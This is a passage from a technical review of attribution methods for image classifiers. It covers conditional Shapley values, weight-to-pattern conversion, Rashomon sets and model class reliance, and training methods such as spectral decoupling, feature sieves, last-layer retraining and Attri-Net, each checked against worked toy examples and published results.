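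To compare the two types of network, the team kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of each average map and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. With front-facing slices, the overlap was 0.67 for LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, and 0.64 for plain gradients. Side-on slices gave little or no overlap. Martin and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be one reason for the differences, since the disease affects many connected regions and different networks can reach the same prediction from different regions. The maps would differ in this way if each network ignored some of the available cues, but they could also differ because the methods work differently on the two architectures.

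Martin and colleagues also treat agreement between attribution methods as a sign that the marked regions are valid. Agreement among the gradient-based methods is weak evidence, because they all start from the same gradients and can share the same errors, as four methods did in Clark and colleagues' lightness experiment. Martin and colleagues had no ground truth for individual patients, and the maps alone can't show whether a network relied on the ventricles.

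The Swap Test, which Munroe and colleagues describe in their review, could answer that question. Researchers take a scan from the other class, such as a healthy person's, and replace one patch with the corresponding patch from the patient's scan. The change in the classifier's output, averaged over several healthy scans, shows how much that patch matters. Researchers could use a class-difference map to choose which regions to swap. Because the damage in different regions is partly redundant, they would need to swap regions together as well as one at a time.

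## Giving credit through correlations in the data and through sets of models

A class-difference map recovers the cues that a classifier ignores because the map is made without the classifier. Two other approaches keep the classifier. The first adds information about correlations between cues in the data, so a cue that the classifier ignores can get a score if it is correlated with one that the classifier uses. The second compares many accurate models, because a cue that one model ignores may be essential to another.

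The two-cue model f(x) = x₁ is a convenient test for both approaches. The first cue (the face) always equals the label, and the second (the tail) matches it 90 per cent of the time. When both cues are 1, gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with independent draws all give the scores (1, 0).

### Filling in absent cues from matching cases

Shapley values depend on v, the expected output when some cues are absent, and independent draws fill those cues in without regard to the ones present. *Conditional Shapley values* fill them in from cases that match the cues present. Among photographs in which the tail points to "dog", the face does too in 90 per cent, so

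v(x₂ alone) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

With independent draws this value was 0. The other three values stay the same: 0 with neither cue, 1 with x₁ alone and 1 with both. The two orders of revealing the cues now give different results:

- If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing.
- If x₂ comes first, it adds 0.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2.

The averages are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so the tail gets 40 per cent of the credit for an output it cannot change.

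*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula that produces the same result. In a linear model of two standardised cues, a cue with zero weight gets half the product of its correlation with the other cue, the other cue's weight and its own value. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.4. An unused cue that exactly copied the used one would get 0.5, the same score as the used cue. In a photograph where the tail points the wrong way, the used cue gets 1.4 and the tail gets −0.4.

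Duplicate features also split the credit. If a model uses only one pixel and 99 others always have the same value, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of the credit. A feature's score therefore depends on which others the analyst includes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance, and including it in the explanation lowered the relative importance of the other four.

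### A repair or an error

Researchers disagree about whether giving an unused cue a score improves the attribution map or makes it worse. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that doing so violates the dummy axiom.

In 2019, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum made a causal argument against conditional values, an argument that Rozenfeld summarises and extends. They distinguish the things in the world from the numbers that enter the model. A dog's face and tail have a common cause, but the pixel values that represent them do not affect each other, so anyone can change the tail's pixels in a file without changing the face's. Explaining an output means asking what happens when someone sets an input to a given value, which is what independent draws calculate.

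Rozenfeld adds that conditional values average the scores from two causal assumptions. The scores would be (1, 0) if x₁ caused x₂ and (0.2, 0.8) if x₂ caused x₁, which average to (0.6, 0.4), although neither faces nor tails cause the other. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it on correlated features.

This is a good reason not to read the 0.4 as an effect of the tail on the output, but a weaker reason not to read it as evidence about the output. Someone who can see only the tail should raise their expectation of the model's output from 0 to 0.8, regardless of the causal relationships involved.

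Aas, Jullum and Løland instead favour conditional values and developed several ways to estimate them. The usual argument for conditional values is that independent draws test the model on impossible cases, such as a ten-year-old with a driving licence. The model never saw such cases in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, note that others have exploited this weakness to hide a model's bias from its explanation, so independent draws can also mislead an auditor.

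Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They call independent draws "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", a distinction close to the one between the auditor and the scientist. Michiels and colleagues agree that different readers need different explanations, and illustrate this with the model f = X₁ in two imaginary settings. In a court, X₁ is a previous conviction and X₂ is race, and the explanation should show that the model does not use race. In a hospital, X₁ is a high heart rate and X₂ is obesity, and they argue that a patient at risk of a heart attack should learn that obesity matters, because losing weight could lower the heart rate.

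In the hospital example, conditional values alone cannot justify the advice to lose weight. The advice is sound only if obesity raises the heart rate, and the score would be the same if the two were merely correlated. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal knowledge would be preferable, but point out that it is often unavailable.

They propose splitting each conditional value into a part from the model's direct use of the feature and a part from the feature's correlation with others. For the two-cue model, x₁ gets 0.6 + 0 and x₂ gets 0 + 0.4. The auditor can use the first number and the scientist the second. This seems better than reporting conditional values in a single map, which would mark the tail without showing why.

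Michiels and colleagues also object to the label "true to the data", because conditional values still depend on the model. They are right, since the scores would be (0.4, 0.6) if the model were g(x) = x₂, even with the same data.

More seriously for the scientist, conditional values can credit an input that has no relation to the target. Suppose the target and the noise in the earlier suppressor model, x₁ − x₂, are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. When the target is 1 and the noise is −1, the conditional scores are 0.5 each, although x₂ alone carries no information about the target. Wilming and colleagues saw this in their 8 by 8 images. The averaged maps from a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gave significant importance to the corner that contained only the distractor.

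### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues supported their view with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much further when the Shapley values were computed with independent draws.

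For a linear model, this result is guaranteed. With independent draws, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the method measures without testing the method.

The second experiment is more informative because the correct answer was set independently of the model. Chen and colleagues started with activity data for 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and ranked all the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

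Conditional values ranked more of the 40 true genes near the top than independent draws did, at every reported position in the ranking. This is probably because the lasso sometimes kept a correlated gene in place of a true one, and conditional values gave the true gene some of the correlated gene's credit.

Chen and colleagues also tried changing the model instead of the formula. An elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is smaller when correlated genes share weight. For two exact copies of a gene, weights of 1 and 0 have squares that sum to 1, while two weights of 0.5 have squares that sum to 0.5. With independent draws, the elastic net also recovered more true genes than the lasso, and it worked about as well as changing the formula. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds.

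The two remedies produce different kinds of map. In the two-cue data, a linear model fitted by least squares with a penalty equal to the sum of its squared weights has weights of about 0.40 and 0.24. This model still classifies every case correctly and also uses x₂, so an ordinary map that marks x₂ is faithful to it. The lasso's conditional map, by contrast, credits genes that the lasso never uses.

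Both remedies can also give credit to a gene that has no effect on the response but is correlated with one that does. In this simulation they recovered more true genes overall, but they could recover fewer if each true gene were correlated with dozens of genes that have no effect.

### Conditional values for images

Conditional values are much harder to calculate for images than for spreadsheet data. Sarpong and Commey note that they require estimating the model's expected output given each group of features. Chen and colleagues made this manageable by assuming a linear model and normally distributed inputs, but these assumptions don't suit a neural network that classifies photographs.

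An analyst could divide a photograph into a few dozen regions and train a generator to fill in the missing ones. The map would depend on the generator. If the generator added a plausible cat's face above a dog's tail half the time, the tail would get no credit, because v(tail alone) would be 0 again. If it always added a dog's face, the tail would get as much credit as the face. The map alone would not show whether the tail's credit reflected a fact about dogs or an error in the generator.

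### From weights to patterns

Neuroscientists met a similar problem when interpreting linear classifiers of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) contrast a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which only has to decode brain activity accurately, with surgery, where the surgeon has to know which tissue serves a particular function. The surgeon could cut in the wrong place by trusting the weights, because a weight can be small where the signal is present and large where it is absent.

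Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the inputs vary together:

pattern = covariance matrix × weights

For a model with one output, each entry in the result is the covariance between an input and that output. In the two-cue data, each cue has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so the weights (1, 0) become the pattern (1, 0.8). The second entry is large because the tail varies with the output, even though the model gives the tail zero weight.

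The same multiplication removes suppressors, unlike conditional Shapley values. In the example where x₂ is pure noise, the output x₁ − x₂ equals the target, and the noise has no covariance with the target, so the multiplication turns the weights (1, −1) into the pattern (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels, using the arrangement of signal and distractor that Wilming and colleagues later adopted. The patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal. They were computed from three types of classifier, whose raw weights had correlations of only 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 with it. But the covariance between each channel and the class label, which can be computed without a classifier, did about as well as the patterns.

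For ordinary least squares, the pattern is exactly the covariance between each input and the label, so nothing in it is specific to the model. The table shows how this affects the model that reads only x₁ and the model that reads only x₂ on the two-cue data when both cues are 1.

| Method | Scores for f(x) = x₁ | Scores for g(x) = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, independent draws | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
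| Conditional Shapley values | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Pattern | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) |

The two models have no cue in common, yet their patterns are nearly the same. An auditor who saw only the pattern could easily mistake one model for the other. This helps a scientist, because the finding depends less on which model training happened to produce.

A pattern also describes the whole dataset rather than one case. It is (1, 0.8) for every photograph, including those without a tail. Wilming and colleagues noticed this with PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that extend patterns to neural networks. The methods' maps of single images scored best of all those tested, but they closely matched the average map and barely resembled the image being explained. If only some patients have a second lesion, a doctor cannot use a map like this to tell which ones.

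On real scans, converting weights to patterns can change the conclusion. In *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, Li, Segel and colleagues (2024) predicted the ages of 965 adults between 22 and 35 from the strength of 55,278 brain connections. The largest raw weights clustered in networks associated with attention and control. After the conversion, the clusters included connections between visual and auditory areas, which also stood out when the team correlated each connection with age.

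Neither result could be checked against a known answer. Predicted and true ages correlated at less than 0.4, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the prediction behind it. They also found patterns to be more stable than weights, but in Li and colleagues' study, the networks marked using the raw weights agreed better between two days of scanning (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) than those marked using the patterns (0.64). Stability is a poor guide here anyway, because a classifier can consistently ignore the same cue.

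Patterns take little computation for images because they need only one covariance per pixel. They make sense only if a pixel means the same thing in every image, which is roughly true of aligned brain scans but not of photos of dogs, which can stand anywhere in the frame. A covariance also misses any cue whose average is the same in both classes, such as the three-band cue that Shah and colleagues studied.

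### Explaining a comparison between groups

If the covariance with the label works as well as the pattern, a scientist may not need a classifier. They can use a statistical test to check whether two groups differ, then work out which parts of the images account for the difference. A simple test statistic is the squared distance between the groups' average images. In the two-cue data, the averages differ by 2 in x₁ and by 1.6 in x₂, so the statistic is 4 + 2.56 = 6.56. The tail, x₂, accounts for 39 per cent of this, and it can't be discarded during training because the test doesn't involve any.

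More powerful tests bring back the old problems because many of them allow for correlations within each group, as Hotelling's T² does, and so can give credit to suppressors. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the groups differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second, and the two channels share noise. The adjusted squared distance between the groups is 21.4 with both channels and 8.8 with the first alone. An explanation based on leaving out one channel at a time would mark the second as important, though the groups have the same average there.

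A test can also compare features that a neural network extracts from the images. If the network is trained to separate the groups, a stronger cue can keep it from learning a weaker one, as happens in a classifier. A network trained without the group labels avoids this problem, but the test can then detect only differences in features that the network encodes.

An explanation of a test, like a class-difference map, will include differences in age or scanner. An auditor can learn nothing about a hospital's classifier from such an explanation.

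### The range of reliance across good models

The methods so far use one model or none. Fisher and colleagues consider a set of models, because two analysts with the same data can arrive at equally accurate models that rely on different information. Their *Rashomon set* contains every model of a chosen type whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a cue across this set.

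In the two-cue data, let the loss be the error rate, the reference model be f(x) = x₁ and the margin be 0.1. The reference model makes no errors. The model that reads x₂ alone has an error rate of 0.1, which is just within the margin. Shuffling x₂ raises that model's error from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the reference model's error at 0. Reliance on x₂, measured as added error, therefore ranges from 0 to 0.4, while reliance on x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.5.

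Fisher and colleagues explain that if the upper end of the range is low, no good model relies much on the cue, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of performance. If the lower end is high, every good model relies heavily on it. In the example, both cues have a lower end of 0, so a model can do without either one. The range does not depend on how anyone trains the models, so accidents of training do not affect it.

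The usual alternative is to delete a cue and retrain. Deleting x₂ would not reduce accuracy, since x₁ is enough, so this test would miss the tail that model class reliance finds.

The result depends on the margin, however. Suppose each classifier always gives the same answer for the same cues. With a margin of 0.05, the set still includes a classifier that answers "dog" only when both cues indicate a dog, and the upper end of the range for x₂ is 0.2. With any smaller margin, no classifier in the set relies on x₂, so the tail again gets no credit. An exact copy of the strong cue would get credit even with no margin. Finding a weaker cue requires accepting worse models, and someone has to choose how much worse they can be.

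A high upper end doesn't prove that a cue is class-relevant either. In the example from Ewald and colleagues, multiplying the difference between the model's two identical, irrelevant inputs by any number leaves the loss unchanged, but multiplying it by 10 raises the error that shuffling adds from 2 to 200. The resulting models all belong to the Rashomon set, so the upper end for a useless input has no limit unless the analyst restricts the size of the weights. Anyone looking for signs of a disease should therefore also check that each cue is associated with the label.

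Fisher and colleagues also define conditional reliance, which shuffles a cue only among cases that have the same values for the other cues. Swapping tails only between photographs whose faces indicate the same class leaves the error of the model that uses the tail at 0.1. The range for x₂ shrinks from 0–0.4 to a single point at 0, because the tail has no information that the face lacks. Conditioning therefore removes credit from a redundant cue, which is nearly the opposite of its effect on Shapley values, where it gives such a cue credit.

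Auditors can use the range to estimate limits on how much a model relies on a feature, even if they cannot inspect the model. Fisher and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using records of 3,373 defendants, they searched for models that predicted the COMPAS score well and measured how far those models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relied on those factors to the same degree as COMPAS.

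The ranges can be wide. In simulations with two variables, Fisher and colleagues used linear models to try to estimate how much a curved relationship relied on each variable. Under moderate curvature, their intervals remained reliable while standard ones began to fail, but theirs were typically two to four times as wide. Both kinds failed when the curvature was strong.

### Clouds of importance

A separate range for each cue does not show how the cues trade off. For example, ranges of 0 to 0.5 for the face and 0 to 0.4 for the tail would not rule out an accurate model that uses neither. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) records the combinations by representing each model in the Rashomon set as a point whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each cue. The *variable importance cloud* is the set of these points.

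In the two-cue data, the model that uses the face is at (0.5, 0) and the model that uses the tail is at (0, 0.4). The classifier that requires both is at (0.25, 0.2), halfway between them. The downward slope indicates that the cues can replace each other. No point lies near (0, 0), so every good model relies on at least one of them. Neither an attribution map nor a pair of ranges shows this.

Dong and Rudin applied their method to data on reoffending, marketing data and an image task based on VGG16, an older image classifier. In each, they found that the importance of a variable could differ greatly between models of nearly equal accuracy. They define the margin as a percentage of the best model's loss. In the two-cue data that loss is zero, so the margin would also be zero, the set would contain only perfect classifiers, and the tail would vanish.

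Rashomon sets also change with the sample of data. The Rashomon importance distribution, a 2023 method that Rudin also worked on, deals with this by resampling the data at random many times, finding the Rashomon set for each sample and pooling the importance scores. In simulations, it ranked variables correctly where other methods failed. In an analysis of the genes of people with HIV, it highlighted a gene that researchers had not previously linked to the virus.

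### Searching the set for neural networks

These methods work best for models simple enough to search thoroughly. For linear models, finding the highest and lowest reliance is a standard optimisation problem with a known solution, and Fisher and colleagues extended this to a family of flexible curves. They describe finding these limits for neural networks as an open problem, because even finding the single network with the lowest loss is still unsolved.

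Training many networks from different random starting weights can greatly understate how much reliance on a cue varies among accurate models, because networks trained in the same way tend to rely on the same cues. On Shah and colleagues' data, for example, a thousand more networks would probably have shown zero reliance on the slab cues. Yet the networks that learned the slab cues once the linear cue was removed were just as accurate, so they belong to the same Rashomon set even if it allows no loss of accuracy.

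## Training a classifier to use more of the cues

Another remedy is to change the classifier itself. If it learns to use the tail as well as the face, a faithful map will mark both. Shah and colleagues tried two obvious methods, combining several networks and training one on harder examples, but neither made the networks use the complex cues when simpler ones were present.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

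An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data with one linear cue that was right 75 per cent of the time and many seven-band cues that were always right. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all scored 75 per cent, no better than a single network. Every network had learned the linear cue, so they all misclassified the same examples.

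Ensembles helped when all the cues were equally complex, because different networks then learned different cues. A single network scored about 75 per cent on such data, and ensembles of five and ten networks beat it by roughly 15 and 20 points. An ensemble therefore uses more cues than a single network only if chance determines which cues each network learns.

Adversarial training seemed more promising, because an attacker should find it hard to mislead a network that uses many cues without making large alterations to the data. The team tested this on data with ten five-band and ten seven-band cues. A network using only the five-band cues could withstand alterations with a total size of up to 0.30, and one using all twenty cues could withstand 0.62. Networks trained against alterations of up to 0.25 withstood them by combining several five-band cues, but still did not use the seven-band ones.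 Training against larger alterations failed, and the networks did no better than guessing.

Changing the network's starting weights worked better. The team first trained a network on seven-band cues alone, then continued on data that included a linear cue. The network began to use the linear cue but still relied somewhat on the seven-band cues. When the starting weights were closer to random than to those of the trained network, the network ended up using only the linear cue. This suggests that it may help to train a medical classifier first on patients who lack the most common lesion.

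In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained the networks in an ensemble to differ from one another. On Shah and colleagues' combined images of digits and photographs, networks trained with a constrained form of gradient descent encoded the photographs better in later rounds of training than in early ones. But in a test on unfamiliar images, ensembles built this way did no better than ordinary ones. Another method, which made the networks differ in which images they represented as similar, beat ordinary ensembles on images but not in language modelling.

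### Penalising confident outputs

To stop a strong cue from using up the error signal, *Gradient Starvation* proposes *spectral decoupling*, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In terms of each example's margin m, the loss is

loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × Σ m²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The error signal pushes the margin up and the penalty pushes it down, and they balance when

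1 ÷ (1 + e^m) = λm

With λ = 0.01, this happens at a margin of about 3.4. Under the same assumptions as the theorem on starvation, every training example ends up with this margin. Suppose a dog's face is clear in some photographs and half hidden in others. A network that used only the face would be more confident about the clear ones, so it would need another cue, such as the tail, to give every photograph the same margin.

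But a network can give every example the same margin without using every cue. In the earlier linear model with a bright and a faint cue, the penalty stops training at a margin of 3.4, but the bright cue still supplies 94 per cent of that margin. If the first cue instead has size 2 in half the examples and 1 in the rest, while the second always has size 1, the only weights that give every example a margin of 3.4 are 0 for the first cue and 3.4 for the second, so the network drops the stronger cue.

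Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network relying on shape could be expected to score at most 75 per cent. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test, and one trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent.

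The team then checked whether the second network had stopped using colour. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4 per cent, the score expected from a network that follows colour. With the digits restored, the ordinary network scored 23.9 per cent and the second network scored 67.2 per cent. The second network had therefore learned to use shape as well as colour, as a more complete attribution map would require.

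But its accuracy on the training data was only 70.0 per cent, compared with 91.1 for the ordinary network. The team had also tuned λ on test images with the colours mostly reversed. They acknowledge that this is not valid in general, since developers rarely know in advance which cue will fail.

### The feature sieve

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, erase easy cues from the network's early layers instead of from the image. Their procedure has three steps:

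1. Attach a small extra classifier, the *auxiliary head*, to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the label. This does not change the main network.
2. At regular intervals, freeze the head and adjust the layers below it so that the head gives every class the same probability.
3. Continue training the main network, and repeat.

The second step removes the information the head was using, so the later layers have to learn from what remains. The head's size and position determine how complex the erased cues can be. Tiwari and Shenoy chose these settings and the strength of the erasing based on accuracy on a separate validation set.

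The method greatly improved accuracy on photographs in which the usual background cues fail. In one test, networks trained on photographs of activities against typical backgrounds, such as climbing on rock, then classified the same activities against other backgrounds, such as ice. Accuracy rose from 35.3 to 65.8 per cent, although the best competing method reached 64.4. On photographs of animals, some in unfamiliar settings, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 86.2 per cent.

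The shuffling tests suggest that the sieve replaces one cue with another. Tiwari and Shenoy trained networks on images that combined digits and photographs, and chose the settings that favoured the photographs. With the digits shuffled, these networks scored 62 per cent, compared with 58 for ordinary ones. With the photographs shuffled, they scored 49 per cent, compared with 100. They could no longer use the digits and had gained little from the photographs. The exchange worked better on coloured digits, where the networks switched almost completely from colour to shape. If a dog classifier switched from the face to the tail in this way, its attribution map would highlight the tail and leave out the face.

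### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks often encode the cues they seem to ignore. They trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which the strong cue no longer predicted the label.

One dataset shows water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. A network trained only on images whose background matched the bird scored just 38.4 per cent on its worst combination of bird and background. It scored 94 per cent when the birds were on a plain grey background, so it could recognise them but gave more weight to the background. Much of its ability to recognise birds may have come from pretraining on ImageNet.

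The team also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which pair a digit with another picture. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer could classify by the other half of the image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer still did well if the other half showed a second digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore an extreme case. A few training images in which the digit did not match the label were enough for the network to encode the weaker cue, though not necessarily to use it much.

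Retraining the last layer can make a classifier use a cue that it encodes but ignores, and researchers need to know only the strong cue to do this. For Alzheimer's disease, they could retrain the layer on patients and controls with similar hippocampal volumes, then see what else it uses. But hippocampal volume, the strong cue, wouldn't help distinguish these two groups, so the classifier may again swap one cue for another instead of using both.

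Reweighting also has limits. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of conflicting images that a network classified by shape from 21 to 34 per cent. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81 per cent.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined maps as well as accuracy. The study used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. After retraining, the class activation maps marked the lesion more strongly but sometimes still marked the patch. The new layer had kept some units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one.

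Another possible problem is that the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. The team had pasted patches onto the malignant images, while the benign images had real ones. This could explain why the retrained network was 99 per cent accurate on malignant lesions and 96 per cent on benign ones when they had a patch, but only 86 and 78 per cent when they did not. If so, the map would correctly mark the patches.

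### Attri-Net: classifying from the map

Sun and colleagues built the map into the classifier. Attri-Net checks chest X-rays for several diseases, and handles each disease in three steps:

1. A generator similar to VA-GAN's produces a map M of the changes that would make the X-ray look free of the disease.
2. The network averages the map within squares 32 pixels wide, which reduces a 320 by 320 map to 100 numbers.
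3. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

The explanation is the map multiplied by the weights. Because the classifier's only input is the averaged map, the explanation directly shows how each area contributed to the result.

The team also tried *guidance*, an extra training penalty on the share of the map that falls outside the area where the disease usually appears. The table shows results on three collections of X-rays. Accuracy is on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Localisation is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the area an expert marked.

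| Measure and model | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ResNet-50 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| Accuracy, Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy, Attri-Net with guidance | 0.848 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Localisation, SHAP on ResNet-50 | 0.219 | 0.278 | 0.067 |
| Localisation, Attri-Net | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
| Localisation, Attri-Net with guidance | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |

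Attri-Net was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Without guidance, its maps were no better localised overall than SHAP's, but they were much better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. In grids of one X-ray with a disease and three without it, between 68 and 95 per cent of the map's score fell on the diseased one.

Neither measure tests whether the map is complete. A map that marked only one corner of one lesion would get a perfect localisation score. Accuracy doesn't show this either, since versions of Attri-Net trained with different combinations of penalties had similar accuracy but very different maps.

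A map tied to the decision can still be incomplete, because the classifier can give part of M a weight near zero. A sign of disease in that area would appear in M but not in the weighted map, which shows what the decision used. M is meant to contain all the evidence for the disease, so comparing the two maps could reveal signs that the generator found and the classifier ignored.

The weighted map is also faithful only to the last part of the process. The generator is itself a deep network, and the map doesn't show why it made a particular change. For example, a label in the corner of an X-ray could cause the generator to draw changes over the heart.

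Sun and colleagues came close to testing this by adding a text label to half of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The label was clearly visible in the average map for that disease, where 75 per cent of its pixels ranked in the map's top tenth. It also appeared faintly in the average map for fluid in the lungs, which the team had not linked to the label. They suggest this is because the two conditions often occur together. If so, Attri-Net can pick up quite weak associations, so it may also be able to find secondary cues.

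With guidance, the label almost disappeared from the map. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied on the label less, but guidance directly penalises marks in that area of the map. Hesse and colleagues found that a similar penalty could clear a patch from the map while the network still relied on the patch. Adding the label to X-rays of normal hearts would show whether it still affected the prediction.

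### What the extra cues cost

The next table compares ordinary networks with retrained ones. The last column gives accuracy on the group that the ordinary network classified least accurately, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women.

| Task | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on that group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Spectral decoupling | 94.6 → 91.6 | 40.4 → 83.2 |
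| Hair colour | Last-layer retraining | 95.3 → 91.3 | 46.9 → 88.3 |
| Birds | Last-layer retraining | 98.1 → 94.2 | 74.9 → 92.9 |
| Skin lesions | Last-layer retraining | 90.1 → 87.4 | 64.4 → 85.8 |

The large gains in the last column came with losses of about three or four points on average, because the strong cue is right in most images. If that stays true after deployment, the ordinary network will be more accurate. But there isn't always a loss, and the feature sieve raised accuracy from 90.8 to 97.8 per cent on ImageNet-9, a set of ordinary photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that networks tend to perform better when the strength of their bias towards simple functions suits the task.

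The additional cues may also be unreliable. *Beyond Classification* (2026) showed a network trained on breast ultrasound images the lesion alone or the background alone, and measured how cleanly its internal features separated the classes. The score (maximum 1) was 0.25 for the lesion and 0.63 for the background. Encouraging such a network to use every predictive cue could strengthen its reliance on the background.

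Small datasets add to the risk. Marty and colleagues give a formula for how much data makes a complex cue worth using, and forcing a network to use the cue with less data than that may lead it to fit noise.

### Whether the maps become more complete

Most of these studies measured accuracy, which can't show whether a map now includes more of the relevant cues. Neither the spectral decoupling experiments nor Kirichenko and colleagues' study of last-layer retraining evaluated maps. Tiwari and Shenoy showed Grad-CAM maps for six photographs, in which the highlighted areas moved from the background to the main object, but they did not score the maps.

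Comparing two networks' maps of the same photograph is still useful. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous features, such as artificial lesions, can make attribution methods look better than they are. The comparison avoids part of this problem because the photograph's features are equally conspicuous in both cases. If the maps differ, the networks must differ too, although the difference could be in something other than their reliance on the cue.

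Several 2026 studies also train the map along with the classifier, but with a different aim. *Learning To Focus* (2026) penalises a network when its map gives the background more weight than the relevant anatomy. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) penalises the share of the map's strongest evidence that falls outside boxes drawn around each abnormality. It does not require the map to fill the boxes, because that would teach the model to "spread its evidence over healthy regions". A map that marks only one of a patient's three lesions of the same kind therefore incurs no penalty.

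*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) scores attribution maps on images where the correct pixels to mark are known to be those of a set of triangles. It also requires an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that the model can recover its prediction from the marked parts alone. A map that marks only a dog's face can meet that requirement even though it leaves out the tail.

The images that combine a digit with a photograph would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one network normally and another with spectral decoupling, shuffle each half of the images in turn to measure how much each network relies on it, and record how much of each attribution map falls on each half. If the second network relied on both halves but its map still marked only the digit, the attribution method would be at fault.

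Even if the new map is complete, it explains a different classifier. That may suit a scientist looking for signs of disease. But an auditor who wants to know why a hospital's existing classifier called a scan "diseased" still needs a map of that classifier, unless the hospital replaces it with the retrained one.
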